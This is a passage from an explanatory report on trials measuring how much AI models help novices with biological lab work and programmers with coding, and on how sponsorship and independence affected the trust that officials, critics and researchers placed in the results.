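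Bengio and colleagues' report came out just before the largest laboratory trial. It noted that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund a study of novices that had not yet reported its results, apparently the Active Site trial, which appeared later the same month. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, could draw on more evidence. It describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater in digital work. However, it wrongly reports that novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial were "4.16 times more accurate" with AI. That figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

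### The pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran one of the first public uplift trials with physical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. They had to insert a ring of DNA into the bacteria, grow them, switch on production and prepare a sample for a chemical test. The work took about three days. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone.

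Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would put at least three of the four finishers in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. The chemical test found proinsulin, the intended product, in samples from only three of those with ChatGPT and two of those without it.

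The researchers called the result consistent with uplift but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to establish it. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, partly because experts stepped in when participants got stuck. That help makes the comparison harder to interpret, since some people without AI received advice that a lone novice would not have had.

The observations were more informative than the success rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

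The pilot was less independent than its government funding suggests. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI to test how much OpenAI's models help with laboratory work, and said the tests would follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The pilot appears to have come out of that partnership. Nick Generous, one of its four authors, spoke for the laboratory in the announcement. The laboratory paid for the research, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. The researchers thank two OpenAI employees, including Tejal Patwardhan, the first author of the company's GPT-4 trial.

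Los Alamos announced that it would test experts with GPT-4o, but the pilot tested novices with o1. Such a change is normal in a first attempt, and the researchers disclosed OpenAI's help. Still, the laboratory did not publish the pilot until December 2025, about 17 months after the announcement. By then, OpenAI had already called its work with the laboratory a "successful earlier collaboration" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, which announced a wider partnership that included nuclear security.

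### The UK institute's unpublished details

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023, relied mainly on its own work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

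The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of success rates would be smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times the success rate. The institute did not publish either rate, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made a non-expert almost five times as likely to succeed, and that the institute had tested this in a laboratory. According to the institute, laboratory work confirmed that selected AI-generated protocols were feasible. That work checked the institute's scoring system but did not test whether novices could carry out the protocols.

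The institute also omitted the sample size. If each protocol was a separate observation and the two groups were the same size, an interval that narrow would require at least 130 protocols in each group, so the study may have been much larger than any of Anthropic's planning trials.

The institute's evidence on physical work is much thinner. It wrote that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate, number of participants or result for people without AI, but said it hoped to release more results. People who persist at a difficult task may also ask more questions, so the link does not show that asking questions helped. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the Active Site trial.

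The UK AI Security Institute does not sell AI models, and it gave developers' own results almost no weight. Its findings still depend on cooperation with developers, who work with it to test their safeguards. The institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Officials and developers could therefore know far more about the 4.7 figure than outside scientists. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation", but readers cannot check the report's most striking result on novices.

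### Washington's plans for testing models

The Trump administration based its policy on possible danger and did not rely on a particular trial. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in leading models, but it doesn't discuss the evidence on uplift. It gives the job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called this work important and its inclusion critical. Partnership would give CAISI access to models that outsiders cannot test, but developers could still withhold them if the arrangement were voluntary.

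Three proposals in Congress in late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. None had become law when Transformer described them in its December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could see internal evidence and unreleased models, but they would still have to decide whether to run human trials or rely on faster automated tests.

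*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends pairing uplift studies with practical limits on unacceptable risk. Without such limits, a government could require a trial and still have no agreed way to act on the result.

| Official document | Uplift trials it used | Weight on developers' own results | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | RAND's red-team study | None on biological uplift | Future models may be more dangerous |
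| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | None | None | Calls for government testing |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Its own | Very little | Tests may understate what models can do |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, RAND and OpenAI | Heavy, with industry sources marked | Larger studies needed |

*How four official documents used evidence on biological uplift.*

### Programmers who doubted the productivity claims

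METR's first trial gave sceptics of AI coding tools their most useful result. Mike Judge, a programmer who had liked the tools, wrote in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) that he "suddenly got serious doubts" after reading it. He applied METR's method to his own work, estimating how long each task would take and then flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks, he found that AI had slowed him down by a median of 21%, though he acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant.

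Judge also argued that if AI made programmers far more productive, there should be much more new software. He looked at app releases, new games and website registrations and found no surge. This was a reasonable challenge to claims of tenfold gains, but it could not rule out smaller ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang later found a moderate increase in new apps.

AI developers do not appear to have published a detailed rebuttal of METR's trial. They have mostly offered their own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude. METR's 2026 announcement that newer tools had probably made programmers faster was a stronger reply to anyone still citing the slowdown found in the trial.

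### Doubts about the biological danger

Before Active Site reported, sceptics Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had reviewed the evidence on AI's biological risk in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). They concluded that the available research did not suggest that current models posed an immediate risk, and that much of it was speculative or weak in its methods. Bengio and colleagues cite the review for the argument that equipment, materials and laboratory skill remain serious barriers. Some of the review's authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer, so the sceptical side also had a commercial connection.

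The Active Site trial then supplied the kind of laboratory experiment that had been missing. It supports the claim that physical skill limits novices, and Active Site wrote that the null result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". But Active Site also saw signs of modest help, and the results could not rule out a doubling of success. Citing the trial as proof that AI poses no biological danger goes beyond Active Site's own conclusion.

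Developers have replied implicitly to sceptics through their safety decisions. OpenAI had called its safeguards for GPT-5 a "precautionary approach" in the absence of definitive evidence, and Anthropic had justified those for Opus 4 similarly. A null result from novices using mid-2025 models does not show that companies can rule out danger from newer models or more skilled users. The companies could have used the result to argue for looser and cheaper safeguards. Instead, four months after the result appeared, Anthropic chose to presume that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for known weapons.

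### The charge of fear-mongering

Other critics object to the motives behind developers' warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and did not dispute any trial.

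Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied later that month. He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption weakens the claim that this law was meant to hurt small competitors, though it does not show what Anthropic hoped to gain from regulation in general.

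Sacks had signed the AI Action Plan three months earlier, so he accepted that the government should test models for national security risks. His complaint was mainly about state laws. Anthropic's motives cannot show whether its measurements are right, but results from people with different interests can help. The UK institute found that AI gave a large benefit in writing virus protocols, as Anthropic did in its own trials. The tasks and scoring differed, so the size of Anthropic's estimates remains uncertain, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

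### Did readers trust independence or agreement?

Readers who valued independence above all would use independent trials whatever the results. NTIA's choice of RAND's trial over OpenAI's fits that pattern, but RAND's result was also the more reassuring of the two. Bengio and colleagues gave the most prominence to a company's trial, apparently because it tested a newer model. Neither case shows whether a trial was chosen because its source was trusted or because its conclusion or date was preferred.

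People who accepted an unwelcome result provide better evidence of a trial's credibility. Judge liked AI tools and changed his mind because of a trial. After the Active Site result, some members of a panel of forecasters and biosecurity experts lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Gary Marcus, who usually argues that AI is overrated, accepted OpenAI's data on GPT-4 and concluded that the company had understated the danger. OpenAI sponsored that trial itself, so independence cannot explain why Marcus trusted the data. He could examine the scores because OpenAI had published them, and Judge could copy METR's method because METR had described it in detail.

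Other readers used the studies more selectively. The posts that presented METR's follow-up as proof of an 18% speed-up relied on METR's reputation for independence to support a claim it had declined to make. SecureBio and RAND staff did not dismiss Active Site's null result, but they searched the participants' conversations for an explanation. They might not have done the same if the result had been alarming.

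Some readers judged trials mainly by what they measured. *Press the Red Button, Dave*, an essay from the University of Virginia, praises the Los Alamos pilot for testing practical skill and notes its small size, but does not mention OpenAI's help. *From Protocol to Pipette*, from the same university, treats the Active Site and Scale AI trials as complementary because one tested physical work and the other tested knowledge and reasoning, but does not discuss who paid for either. Readers who consider only what a trial measured would miss a sponsor's influence on the choice of task.
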